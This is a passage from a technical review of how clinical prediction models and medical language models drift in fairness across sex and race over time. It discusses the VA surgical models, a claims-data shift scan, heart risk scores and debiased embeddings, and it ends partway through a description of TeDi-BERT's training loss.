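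accuracy = 0.01 × sensitivity + 0.99 × specificity

and a model that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. The higher accuracy for women therefore means that they had fewer false alarms. The published totals imply that the death model wrongly flagged about 110 of every 1,000 women who survived, compared with about 235 of every 1,000 men.

The models were more likely to miss complications in women than in men. The readmission model flagged about 70% of the men who were later readmitted but only about 56% of the women. For pneumonia, the figures were about 73% and 55%. Too few women in the test data died to show whether the model for death was more sensitive for men or for women.

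The models' higher specificity and lower sensitivity for women probably have the same cause. Women had lower rates of all three outcomes, so their predicted risks tended to be lower, and fewer of them reached a threshold that applied to everyone. Fewer flags among women who later had a complication would lower sensitivity, and fewer among women who did not would raise specificity. AUROC did not differ measurably between the sexes, although the estimates for women were imprecise. Pfohl and colleagues found that even the best possible models can show such gaps, so the starting gaps do not prove that these models fitted women badly.

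Whether men or women were worse served depends on what a hospital does with a flag. If nurses made follow-up calls to flagged patients, more women who needed a call would miss it. If surgeons advised flagged patients against an operation, more men would go without one they would have come through safely.

The race gaps were much smaller. Predictions of death and pneumonia had slightly higher accuracy and specificity for Black patients than for White patients, and predictions of readmission did not differ measurably. Calibration did not differ measurably by race or sex either, but the estimate for women was too imprecise to rule out a large difference. Their O:E ratio for death was 0.34 lower than men's, with a confidence interval from 0.67 lower to 0.09 higher.

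### Readmission

The share of operations followed by readmission fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. The frozen model's overall accuracy and calibration worsened more for readmission than for the other two outcomes, but its sensitivity improved. The model therefore flagged more of the patients who were readmitted, but also more of those who were not.

A fall in the readmission rate could not have caused this by itself, because label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. A larger share of the later operations also involved patients with recorded heart failure (12.3%, up from 9.9% in 2013), kidney failure (14.6%, up from 11.5%) or high blood pressure with complications (10.5%, up from 5.9%). If these conditions raised the model's risk predictions, it would have flagged more patients. The patients may have been sicker, or doctors may have recorded their illnesses more fully.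 Davis and colleagues did not test either explanation.

In the frozen model, the gaps between women and men in accuracy and specificity widened. Women already had the higher figures, so men's fell further, and false alarms increased more among men. This is possibly because more men had predicted risks just below the threshold, so a general rise in predictions would have pushed more of them over it.

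Recalibration worked best for this outcome. It returned overall accuracy and calibration to their starting levels or better, and brought the gaps between women and men in accuracy and specificity back to nearly their original size.

It also lowered overall sensitivity to below its 2013 level, because fewer patients now reached the 8.8% threshold.

That matters especially for women, because the model's sensitivity was initially about 14 points lower for them than for men. The article's main text does not report how this gap changed over the ten years. The recovery in the accuracy gap is therefore not evidence that the model became better at identifying women who would return to hospital, and it may have become worse.

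The frozen readmission model deteriorated at a similar pace for Black and White patients. The performance gaps between the two groups stayed about the same, and recalibration did not change their size. Black patients had more readmissions than White patients during this time, especially between 2016 and 2020, so a difference in outcome rates need not lead to a growing performance gap. Calibration began to diverge between the two groups in 2023, but the study ended that September, too soon to tell whether the divergence would last.

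### Death

The gaps in accuracy and specificity between women and men also widened in the frozen death model, and both measures again fell further for men. Recalibrating the model twice kept its overall calibration stable but did not restore its overall accuracy. The recalibrations slowed the widening of the gaps between women and men but did not return them to their original size.

The evidence that recalibration slowed the widening is borderline. The difference between the two versions had a P value of 0.01, meaning there would be a 1% chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. The researchers had decided to report only P values below 0.01 as firm findings.

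The frozen model's calibration for women and men became more similar over time, but the change was small because the 2013 test data already showed almost no difference between them. Calibration for Black and White patients did not diverge over time in either version of the model.

### Pneumonia

The pneumonia model's calibration was slightly worse for women than for men at the start. Over the following years, the gap narrowed because the frozen model's calibration got worse for men while staying about the same for women.

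Recalibration then improved the predictions more for men than for women, so in later years the calibration gap between men and women was larger in the maintained version than in the frozen one. Anyone comparing the two versions only by this gap would choose the frozen one, even though its predictions were worse for men and no better for women.

Davis and colleagues think that men benefited more because they made up 91% of the operations. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts 260 pneumonia cases among men and 10 among women, and 200 men and 10 women get pneumonia. The predictions for women are right on average, but the total is too high, so the hospital lowers everyone's predicted risk by 22%. The model now predicts 202 cases among men, which is almost right, and fewer than 8 among women, which is too low. The overall O:E ratio is 1.0, but the correction has introduced an error for women.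 The actual recalibrations did not go that far, but they also applied one correction to both sexes.

The sex gaps in accuracy and specificity widened in the frozen model, whereas the calibration gap narrowed. False alarms again rose more among men. The article is inconsistent about whether recalibration helped. According to its results section, recalibration had no effect on these gaps (P values of 0.73 to 0.75), but according to its discussion, recalibration reduced some of the drift. The statistical test is the better guide and gives no reason to think recalibration helped.

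The race gap is the only one in the study that clearly grew to the detriment of the group the researchers had classed as disadvantaged. Accuracy and specificity fell for both Black and White patients, but they fell faster for Black patients. As specificity fell, more Black patients who would never develop pneumonia got false alarms. Black patients had started 1.3 points ahead in accuracy, but according to the article the gap grew, so they must have lost that lead and then fallen behind.

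Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close this gap. A hospital using the same monitoring would not have noticed false alarms becoming more unequal. The drift detector tracked only overall calibration, which the updates kept stable, and the calibration gap between Black and White patients showed no significant trend.

The pneumonia model's accuracy also varied by season, even though the month of surgery was one of its inputs. A hospital that compared a winter quarter with a summer quarter could easily mistake the seasonal change for drift.

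### How firm the findings are

Women had 9% of the operations in the monitoring period, or about 3,700 a quarter. Because their death rate was below average, fewer than 36 would typically have died each quarter. With so few deaths, chance would usually move the death model's sensitivity for women by about 7 points from its true value. Specificity depends on the thousands of women who survived, so chance would move it by only about half a point. The study could therefore track false alarms among women precisely, but not missed deaths.

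The researchers tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. Their table of starting gaps has nine performance measures. Testing all nine for three outcomes, two pairs of groups and two versions of each model would make 108 tests. If no gap had really changed, about one of these tests would probably fall below 0.01 by chance.

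The widening sex gap in specificity is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in all three frozen models. The race finding is weaker because it comes from only one outcome, pneumonia. It appeared in both accuracy and specificity, but about 98% of patients did not get pneumonia, so the two measures are nearly identical and cannot confirm each other. The race finding should be checked in other data before anyone treats it as established.

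The trend tests also fitted a straight line through the quarterly gaps. A straight line does not distinguish a slow decline from a sudden change, and all three outcomes had unusual rates in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic began. The article graphs the size of the changes, but its text mostly gives P values. With this many patients, a gap too small to matter to a doctor can still have a very low P value.

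Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, cite the veterans' results as a reason to check how updates affect patient groups. They show that random variation makes the absolute size of a gap look larger than it is, particularly when the true gap is close to zero. The exaggeration can differ between two versions of a model, such as the frozen and maintained versions here, so an update may seem to have widened or narrowed a gap when it did not. Davis and colleagues kept the plus or minus sign of each gap, which prevents this exaggeration on average, but it returns if a reader compares only the sizes.

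The study did not test what caused any of the changes. During those ten years, US hospitals adopted new diagnosis codes, the pandemic disrupted surgery, and women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. Listing the inputs that changed would not identify the cause. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the VA's national risk score without the inputs most associated with drift, its performance drifted just as much.

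The researchers ran the models on past records, so no doctor saw these predictions. In a working hospital, staff might respond to a flag by preventing the pneumonia it predicted, and the patient would then appear in the data as a false alarm. If staff responded differently to flags for women and for men, that could change the gap. The results also do not show how the American College of Surgeons' own calculator performs. The College has updated it repeatedly and recently changed its learning method, but Davis and colleagues note that fairness has not guided when the College updates the tool or how it evaluates new versions.

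Women also make up a much smaller share of patients at the VA than in most health systems. In a hospital where half the surgical patients were women, a shared recalibration would favour men less. It could still put any group that makes up a small share of a hospital's patients at a disadvantage, such as a racial minority or people with a rare condition.

### Follow-up studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-year analysis in another health system. The American Medical Informatics Association's November 2024 conference programme lists a talk on "fairness drift and model sustainability" (AMIA, 2024), but it presented the same study by the same four researchers, so it adds no independent evidence.

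The University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* describes a fairness check of the VA's national risk score in 4.3 million veterans. Because the check used data only from 2016, it could not show whether any gap between groups was growing. Kolla and colleagues followed the same score from 2016 to 2021, but their main results do not compare women with men or one racial group with another. They found little deterioration before the pandemic, whereas the surgical models were recalibrated several times between 2014 and 2018. A model's stability in one use is therefore weak evidence that a model will be stable in another, even within the same health system.

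Davis has since co-written *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which describes the design of a system for overseeing AI tools after Vanderbilt University Medical Center puts them into use. Such a system needs rules for what to do when a gap between patient groups grows. In 2022, Davis and colleagues asked whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. The surgical study gives no threshold for pausing one. Its authors recommend that hospitals set out in advance what they expect of each model for each group, and how they will weigh a gain in overall performance against a loss for one group.

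## Studies that look for shifts across many outcomes and hospitals

Davis and colleagues measured each group of veterans every quarter, so they could show that the gaps between groups had changed. But they followed three outcomes in one health system, too few to show how common uneven drift is. Larger studies cover hundreds of outcomes but have not compared women with men or one racial group with another. Studies that test a model on later patients sometimes compare such groups, though usually at only one point in time.

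### A scan of 242 outcomes in insurance claims

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) used the records of more than 1.6 million people, most of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They chose 242 common outcomes: 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 types of procedure. For each outcome, they trained a separate model for each year between 2015 and 2020. Each model used over 15,000 possible facts about the patient and the previous 30 days of care to predict whether the patient would have the outcome within three months.

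They then compared each year's model with the previous year's. Laboratory results and procedures allowed five comparisons each. Diagnoses allowed only three, because the researchers needed several years of earlier records to be sure that a diagnosis was new. This gives 1,010 comparisons, which the paper calls tasks. A task has shifted if

φ(f_t, h, D_t) − φ(f_{t−1}, h, D_t) > 0

Here D_t is the data from year t, f_t is the model trained on that year's data, and f_{t−1} is the previous year's model. The rule h selects the patients used for evaluation, either all patients or a subgroup, and φ is a performance measure, in this case AUROC. In words, this year's model does better than last year's on this year's patients.

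The procedure for finding a shifted group works as follows.

1. The researchers set aside some patients for the final test. They fit one logistic regression to last year's remaining patients and another to this year's.
2. They apply both models to this year's remaining patients and mark every record for which last year's model gave the less accurate prediction.
3. They train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, to predict these marks from a patient's inputs and outcome. The tree's rules define the group.
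4. They discard the group if too few of its members have the outcome, if it contains more than three quarters of all records, or if this year's model is not clearly better inside it.
5. They compare the two models' AUROC among group members in the set-aside data. To obtain a P value, they swap the two models' predictions for randomly chosen patients, repeat this 2,000 times, and count how often the difference exceeds the real one.
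6. They adjust for the large number of tests, so that on average no more than 5% of the tasks they flag should be false alarms. They also require a difference in AUROC of more than 0.01.

To test the whole population, they skip the search for a group.

Many studies instead compare a model's performance this year with its own performance last year, which often leads to a different conclusion than comparing it with a model trained on this year's data. In 2020, the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within three months fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but the 2020 model did better still, so the older model was out of date. For a blood test for slow clotting, the 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data also fell short of the 2017 performance, so retraining would not have helped.

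A shift in this sense is therefore different from fairness drift. If a model gets worse for women and the gap between women and men widens, the test still finds no shift when a new model does just as badly for women. The test does find a shift when last year's model is equally out of date for both groups, even though the gap has not changed.

For the population as a whole, 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) had shifted. In 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted care, 62 of 242 tasks (about a quarter) had shifted, compared with fewer than 5% of tasks in earlier years. When the procedure searched for groups, it found a shifted group in 93.0% of tasks.

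### Why 93% is not the share of outcomes with drift by sex or race

The procedure searched thousands of characteristics for a combination that identified patients for whom last year's model performed poorly. It did not compare women with men or Black patients with White patients. The characteristics included demographics, so some groups may have consisted largely of older people or of women, but the paper does not report how often this happened.

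The outcome can also help to define the group. Ji and colleagues give the example of a cancer screening programme that starts inviting people at 45 instead of 50. A model trained before the change would tend to miss the newly detected cancers, so the affected group would be people aged 45 to 50 who receive a cancer diagnosis. A hospital could identify the members of this group only afterwards, because nobody would yet know who has cancer when the model makes its predictions.

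Using the outcome in this way can also produce a group when nothing has changed. Suppose researchers train models A and B on two random halves of one year's records, so that the models differ slightly by chance. The researchers then select the patients with the outcome to whom B gives a higher risk than A does, and the patients without the outcome to whom B gives a lower risk. Within this group, B must separate the two sets at least as well as A does. The same rule would favour B among new patients, because it would use their outcomes too. Testing on set-aside data and adjusting for the number of tests protect against lucky results, but they do not remove B's advantage.

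The actual decision trees only approximate such a rule, and the groups also had to pass the checks on size and effect. For one outcome, Ji and colleagues confirmed that models from different years disagreed more than models trained on different samples from the same year. But they do not report how many of the 1,010 tasks would have passed the full procedure if nothing had changed.

The result also depends on the search tool. In a test on the five most common diagnoses, decision trees found 14 shifted groups, while logistic regression and random forests found none. The 93.0% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often drift is uneven, and it doesn't estimate how often drift differs by sex or race. The researchers' public code also accepts a group chosen in advance, so someone could run the same scan for women, Black patients or people over 65, but the paper doesn't include such an analysis.

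### What had changed in the records

Of the paper's case studies, the one closest to a demographic pattern involves a change in billing. In March 2018, Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, stopped paying for inpatient consultation codes, which specialists use to bill for advising on hospital patients. The share of Medicare patients with such a code in the next three months fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019. Among other patients, it was 0.4% in both years.

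The model's inputs did not include Medicare status, but it had learned that patients with heart failure often had consultations. Heart failure was at least 18 times as common among Medicare patients as among others. After the change, the share of heart failure patients with a consultation code dropped from 7.5% to 1.8%. A model that was right on average for both insurance groups in 2018 would have had an O:E ratio of about 0.3 for Medicare patients in 2019 and 1.0 for everyone else. Doctors may have kept advising on these patients but billed under other codes.

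This is good evidence that an administrative change can affect mainly older people, but Ji and colleagues did not report the model's performance by age, so it does not show whether accuracy differed by age. The same applies to a change in nursing care in 2016. Among patients who had recently left a nursing facility, the share who received nursing care within three months rose from 16% to 55%, compared with a rise from 0.35% to 0.89% in the whole population.

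Three of the shifted laboratory outcomes are estimates of kidney function (eGFR) with "Black" or "non-Black" in their names. These labels refer to versions of a formula, and laboratories printed both values on every report, whatever the patient's race. The shift happened because laboratories replaced the MDRD formula with CKD-EPI between 2017 and 2018. A model trained to predict a low MDRD result could be right about a patient's kidneys and still be counted as wrong, because the laboratory now recorded the result under another name. When the researchers merged the six eGFR outcomes into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients.

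The outcomes that shifted in 2020 included breast cancer screening, cervical screening and gynaecology services. Clinics had postponed routine care because of the pandemic, so models that predicted these services for women went out of date. Colonoscopies, eye care and vaccinations also shifted. The study did not test whether models for women's care went out of date faster than models for men's.

During the pandemic in 2020, claims for diabetes and high blood pressure became less common, while prescriptions for the main drugs that treat them became more common. People probably still had these illnesses but saw a doctor less often, so fewer diagnosis codes entered their records. If one group cut back on visits more than another, a model that relied on those codes would have lost more information about that group. This difference between groups is an inference, because the paper gives these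 figures only for all patients together.

### Models tested as if hospitals had deployed them each year

Ji and colleagues compared neighbouring years, but a hospital may use a model for much longer. Zhou and colleagues simulated a hospital that begins using a model on a given date and never updates it, and they tested the model on every later period in the data. They trained one version on all records from before that date and another on only the last four years of those records, or the last four months in the Covid-19 data.

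| Data and predicted outcome | Period | Records | Training data that worked better as the model aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, five-year survival | 1975–2013 | 462,023 | All earlier data |
| Colon cancer, five-year survival | 1975–2013 | 254,112 | Little difference |
| Lung cancer, five-year survival | 1975–2013 | 457,695 | All earlier data |
| US Covid-19 hospital patients, death | 2020–2022 | 941,140 | Latest four months |
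| Pennsylvania Covid-19 patients, death within 90 days | 2020–2022 | 35,293 | All earlier data |
| MIMIC-IV, death in intensive care | 2009–2020 | 53,050 | All earlier data |
| Liver transplant candidates, death within 180 days | 2005–2017 | 143,709 | All earlier data |
| MIMIC chest X-rays, 14 findings | 2010–2018 | 376,204 | All earlier data |

In the last four datasets, the full history probably helped because it contained more data. Its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers cut it down to the size of the four-period window. The national Covid-19 data had the most records and the fewest inputs, so the model gained little from extra patients and more from recent ones.

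The best model at the start was not always the best later. When data from different years were randomly mixed, a neural network had a slightly higher AUROC than logistic regression for all three cancers. In simulated use, logistic regression overtook it after about 30 years for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer. Mixing the years also tended to overstate how well models would do in use, as it did in Nestor and colleagues' intensive care data.

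These results combine all patients. A small group might benefit most from accumulated data, because a four-year window may include few people in that group who had the outcome. But older records also reflect older diagnostic habits, such as using the same troponin limit for men and women, which missed some heart attacks in women. The study did not test which effect is stronger.

### Results for women and men among later patients

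To find out whether a gap between the sexes has changed, researchers need four numbers:

change in gap = (women later − men later) − (women earlier − men earlier)

A study that divides only its later patients by sex provides two of the four estimates needed to measure a change in the gap between men and women. All four have random error, so researchers need more patients to detect a change in a gap than to measure the gap once. In 2022, Davis and colleagues listed statistical tests for changes in fairness measures among the problems researchers still had to address.

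*Prediction of Early Hospital Admission (≤24 Hours) After Stroke Using Machine Learning* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in model performance between men and women. The researchers used the records of 1,327 stroke patients at six Chinese hospitals to predict who had reached hospital within 24 hours of their first symptoms. They trained a neural network on 821 patients admitted from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on 506 admitted from 2023 to March 2025. Among the later patients, its AUROC was 0.905 for men and 0.895 for women. It was 0.903 for patients aged 65 or under and 0.883 for older patients.

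Women made up 30% of all patients in the study, which suggests that the later group included about 150 women. With so few, chance alone would typically move their AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03, so the observed difference of 0.01 is consistent with no gap or with a moderate gap in either direction. Zeng and colleagues did the subgroup analysis only on the later patients, so it is unclear whether the fall in overall AUROC, from 0.96 in the training period to 0.90, was larger for one sex than for the other.

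They also reported results by sex only for their best model, and a small gap between the sexes in one model does not show that the gap will be small in another model trained on the same patients. Logistic regression dropped much further than the best model, from 0.96 to 0.76, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found in the cancer data.

Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) found a much larger difference, between boys and girls, in *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. They used the referral note and the child's age, sex and referring department to predict what child psychiatrists at a Turkish university hospital would decide. They trained the models on 447 children from 2013 to 2019 and applied them unchanged to 209 children from 2022 to 2025. For decisions about medication, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)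 was 0.770 for boys and 0.465 for girls. For decisions about coordinating care with other doctors, it was 0.648 for boys and 0.331 for girls.

Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The curve shows how precision changes as a lower threshold raises sensitivity, and AUPRC is roughly the average precision along the curve. As in Paulus and Kent's example, precision depends on how common the outcome is:

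precision = (sensitivity × outcome rate) / [sensitivity × outcome rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − outcome rate)]

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however common the outcome is, but it gives an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate. Suppose a model ranks boys and girls equally well, with an AUROC of 0.80 for both, and 50% of boys and 20% of girls have the outcome. For one plausible shape of ROC curve, the AUPRC would be about 0.84 for boys and 0.65 for girls. The model would seem much worse for girls only because the outcome was less common among them. Zhou and colleagues noticed the same problem over time, as trends in AUPRC partly followed trends in the outcome rate.

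The psychiatry figures alone therefore cannot show that the models ranked girls less accurately. A fair comparison has to include each group's outcome rate and AUROC, which Güneysu and Benk Ayaz report in an appendix. They chose the subgroup analysis after the main study, and some results rested on very few cases, with one outcome occurring in only eight boys. The researchers treat the differences as a possible signal rather than evidence of a gap between the sexes.

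Even if there was a real gap among the later children, it might have been there from the beginning. The share of referrals from the anaesthesiology outpatient clinic also rose from 0.4% to 17.7%. If these referrals involved unequal numbers of boys and girls, the increase would have affected the comparison.

### Heart risk scores

The clearest evidence on how scores that predict heart disease perform over time comes from England. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, followed 3.86 million people between 1998 and 2015, while heart disease and stroke were becoming less common. They built separate models for women and men using the same inputs as QRISK3, a score that British doctors use. They trained the models on people who entered the study before 2010 and tested them on about 800,000 who entered later.

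The models predicted far too much disease among the later patients. When the researchers added the downward trend to the models, average predicted risk fell by 36% for women and 33% for men, and most of the error disappeared. If these lower predictions were right, the original models' O:E ratio among later patients was about 0.64 for women and 0.67 for men. Both ratios would have started close to 1 because each model had been fitted to its own sex, so calibration became much worse, but almost equally for women and men.

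Pate and colleagues adjusted for statins started during the study, because growing use of these cholesterol-lowering drugs was one possible explanation for the trend. Including the trend still reduced predicted risk by about a third in both sexes. They did not compare ethnic groups, which would have been difficult because ethnicity was missing for 69% of the men who entered before 2010 and 33% of those who entered later. The size of the error applies to their model and not directly to the QRISK3 score in use, which receives updates.

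Most other large studies measure gaps only once. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested a score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on 4.75 million US patients. The concordance index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.72 at ages 45 to 54 and 0.57 at ages 85 to 90. At ages 65 to 74, sensitivity was 31 percentage points lower for women than for men, and specificity was 33 points higher. At ages 75 to 84, sensitivity was 17 points lower for Black people than for White people. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. But the study combined records from 1999 to 2020, so it cannot show whether any gap changed during that time.

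Comparing separate studies does not reliably show whether a model has become less accurate over time. US guidelines have recommended the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and have separate versions for Black and White women and men. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that the equations overestimated risk in a set of research cohorts by 22% for White women and 48% for Black men. Among patients of a Kaiser Permanente health system in California, they overestimated it by 68% for White women and 125% for Black men. These differences, including the larger one for Black men, may not reflect a decline in accuracy over time, because the two sets of people also differed in other ways and their heart attacks were identified differently. When the researchers also counted heart attacks that doctors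 had coded as a secondary diagnosis, the largest overestimate in the health system fell from 125% to 106%.

*Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* reports that the equations overestimated risk for all four groups among 1.4 million veterans. The equations put 18.6% of White men, 13.6% of Black men, 5.2% of Black women and 3.9% of White women at or above a risk level that could qualify them for statins, while a model fitted to veterans put those same patients below it. Most of the unnecessary recommendations would therefore have gone to men.

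*Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* found that the equations underestimated risk for Black and White women in an older US cohort, followed between 1988 and 2006. The contrast with the later overestimates may reflect a different outcome rather than a change over time, because the older study counted only deaths, while the equations normally predict non-fatal heart attacks and strokes as well. The definition of the outcome can determine whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, even among the same people. In *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models*, SCORE2 slightly overestimated men's risk when the researchers used its own definition of cardiovascular disease and underestimated it when they used QRISK3's.

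## Experiments with language models trained on older and newer medical text

A medical research paper from 1985 reflects the patients whom doctors had studied by then, and a hospital note from 2005 contains the diagnoses that a doctor considered at the time. A language model usually learns from many years of such text at once, with no indication of which parts are old. If doctors knew less about women's illnesses when they wrote the text, the model may be less accurate for women who become patients later. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing text from different periods or by comparing women with men, but they have rarely done both in the same experiment.

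### Gender associations in sixty years of research papers

Word embeddings place words that people use in similar ways close together, so they pick up associations between illnesses and gender. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compares embeddings trained on general text from different periods and shows that they follow historical trends in stereotypes.

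Rios, Joshi and Shin (2020), in *Quantifying 60 Years of Gender Bias in Biomedical Research with Word Embeddings*, did the same for 26 million titles and abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. They trained separate embeddings for each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. To score a single word, they took pairs such as "man" and "woman", found the main direction in which the paired embeddings differ, and called it g. The score of a word with embedding w is then the dot product

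gender score = w · g

The score's sign shows whether the word is closer to the male or the female side, and a score of 0 means it is closer to neither. Traditional stereotypes, such as linking men with careers and women with families, weakened over the six decades. Terms for many medical conditions, including drug addiction and body dysmorphia, had gender associations as strong in the latest decade as in the first.

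An association between a word and one gender is not always an error. Women have depression almost twice as often as men, so an accurate embedding might place "depression" nearer the female side. *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (2022) reports that embeddings trained on PubMed or MIMIC text placed it nearer the male side, while embeddings trained on general text placed it nearer the female side. The choice of embedding also affected whether a model that used it to predict depression missed fewer cases among women or men.

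### A model trained on one hospital's notes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, further trained SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, on about two million notes from MIMIC-III. This older version of MIMIC covers intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012. They gave the original and further-trained models sentences about a patient with some condition, with the patient's gender left blank, and measured how strongly each model favoured a male or a female word.

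SciBERT significantly favoured one gender in two of eight topics, and the model trained on notes did so in seven. That model had also shifted from slightly favouring female words to almost always favouring male ones. High blood pressure is about equally common in women and men, but 56% of the MIMIC patients whose discharge notes mentioned it were men, and the model came to favour male words for it. It also favoured male words for mental illness, although 52% of the patients whose notes mentioned mental illness were women.

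The researchers then used the model's embeddings in 57 prediction tasks, such as identifying heart failure from the notes. Sensitivity differed significantly between women and men in 13 tasks, and was higher for men in eight of them. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences in 57 independent tests. The team also tried to remove gender from the embeddings during training, using a second network trained to predict the patient's gender from them. The number of tasks with a significant sensitivity gap fell from 13 to nine, but the number with a specificity gap stayed at 20. A new classifier could still extract information about gender from these embeddings.

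Zhang and colleagues did not compare earlier notes with later ones, so these are subgroup gaps and not evidence of fairness drift.

### Women in clinical trials

Later experiments used reports of clinical trials, in which women's participation has changed over time. Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022) summarise the history in *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*. In the early 1960s, doctors discovered that thalidomide, which many women had taken during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects. Researchers then kept women who could become pregnant out of early-phase trials. Some left women out because they did not know how the menstrual cycle would affect results. In 1993, a US Food and Drug Administration guideline and a law covering the National Institutes of Health called for researchers to include women in trials and analyse results by sex.

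Such gaps in knowledge can harm patients. Women clear the sleeping drug zolpidem more slowly than men, so it can impair their driving the next day, but researchers established this only after the drug was on sale.

The participation-to-prevalence ratio measures representation by dividing women's share of trial participants by their share of patients with the disease. *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical Trials* (2024) treats a ratio below 0.8 as under-representation and one above 1.2 as over-representation. The ratios below are calculated from figures that Agmon and colleagues took from trial records and from Maccabi, a large Israeli healthcare provider.

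| Disease | Women among trial participants | Women among patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cirrhosis | 30% | 51% | 0.59 |
| Chronic heart failure | 27% | 44% | 0.61 |
| Heart attack | 25% | 24% | 1.04 |
| Fibromyalgia | 92% | 56% | 1.64 |

The seemingly ideal ratio for heart attacks counts only diagnosed patients. If doctors missed heart attacks in women, as the troponin studies suggest, women's true share of patients was higher and the ratio was too favourable.

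Women's representation in clinical trials has improved. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, cite an analysis of more than 43,000 trial papers in 11 disease categories. Women's participation rose in six categories and did not change in three. In the other two, women had been over-represented, and their share of participants moved closer to their share of patients. Across all categories, women's share of participants was 11 percentage points below their share of patients before 1993 and 5 points below it in 2014–2018.

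A trial can include women without its abstract reporting anything about them. According to *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials*, only 46% of the abstracts in a sample of 632 heart trials mentioned sex or gender, and 40% of the full articles analysed any main result by sex. A model trained only on abstracts would therefore learn about differences between women and men mostly indirectly, for example from which diseases and drugs researchers discuss together.

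### Giving more weight to trials with more women

Agmon and colleagues matched 16,772 trial abstracts from PubMed with the number of women in each trial. They then repeated each abstract in the training text according to that number.

| Women in the trial | Copies of the abstract |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1–10 | 1 |
| 11–100 | 10 |
| More than 100 | 20 |

They trained one set of embeddings on this text and a neutral set on a single copy of every abstract. They compared the two sets by using them as inputs to small neural networks for three tasks.

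The first task was to predict whether two diseases tend to occur together in women, with the correct answers taken from the records of about two million Maccabi patients. The weighted embeddings raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. With them, the network did significantly better for 77 of 265 diseases and significantly worse for two, Alzheimer's disease and gastroenteritis. The same disease can appear in both training and test pairs, which may make the task easier. In a version that predicted individual women's future diagnoses, the gain was smaller, from 0.66 to 0.68 on average for diseases in which trials had under-represented women.

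The other two tasks used MIMIC-III patients. For predicting death or an unplanned return to intensive care within 30 days, AUROC for women rose from 0.67 with the neutral embeddings to 0.69 with the weighted ones. The weighted embeddings worked about as well for women as for men on this task, while the neutral ones had worked less well for women. For predicting length of hospital stay, the average error fell from 4.66 to 4.59 days for women and from 4.64 to 4.60 days for men.

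These results suggest that the choice of training text can narrow a subgroup gap, but they do not establish that the women in the trials were the reason. The rule counts women but ignores their share of participants, so a trial with 150 women and 1,500 men gets 20 copies, while one with 90 women and no men gets 10. The rule therefore also favours large trials, whose findings tend to be more reliable, and this could explain part of the improvement for both sexes. A comparison that weighted abstracts by total participants would help separate the two explanations.

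### How TeDi-BERT makes old and new abstracts look alike

Agmon, Singer and Radinsky tried to use the general improvement in trials over time instead of counting women. Training only on recent abstracts would discard much of the text, so they kept the older abstracts and trained a model, TeDi-BERT, to represent them the same way as newer ones.

BERT is a type of language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the rest of a sentence. Its embedding of a word depends on the surrounding words, whereas the 2022 embeddings gave each medical concept the same numbers in every context. The researchers started with a very small BERT trained on books and Wikipedia, so that nearly all its medical knowledge would come from the trial abstracts. They labelled abstracts from 2010–2013 as old and those from 2016–2018 as new, leaving a gap because medical research changes slowly.

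Training worked as follows.

1. BERT reads an abstract and produces an embedding for each of its first 20 sentences.
2. A classifier uses these embeddings to estimate the probability that the abstract is old.
3. The training procedure adjusts the classifier to make its estimate more accurate. It adjusts BERT in the opposite direction, so that the classifier is more likely to be wrong.
4. BERT also keeps practising on hidden words, so that it continues to learn medical language.
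5. A frozen copy of BERT, trained on all the abstracts in the ordinary way, embeds the same text. The further TeDi-BERT's embeddings move from this anchor, the larger the penalty.

The anchor is necessary because BERT could otherwise defeat the classifier by giving every abstract the same embedding, which would be useless for any medical task. The three goals form a single loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

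BERT's loss = 0.4 × L(words) − 0.3 × L(period) + 0.3 × L(anchor)

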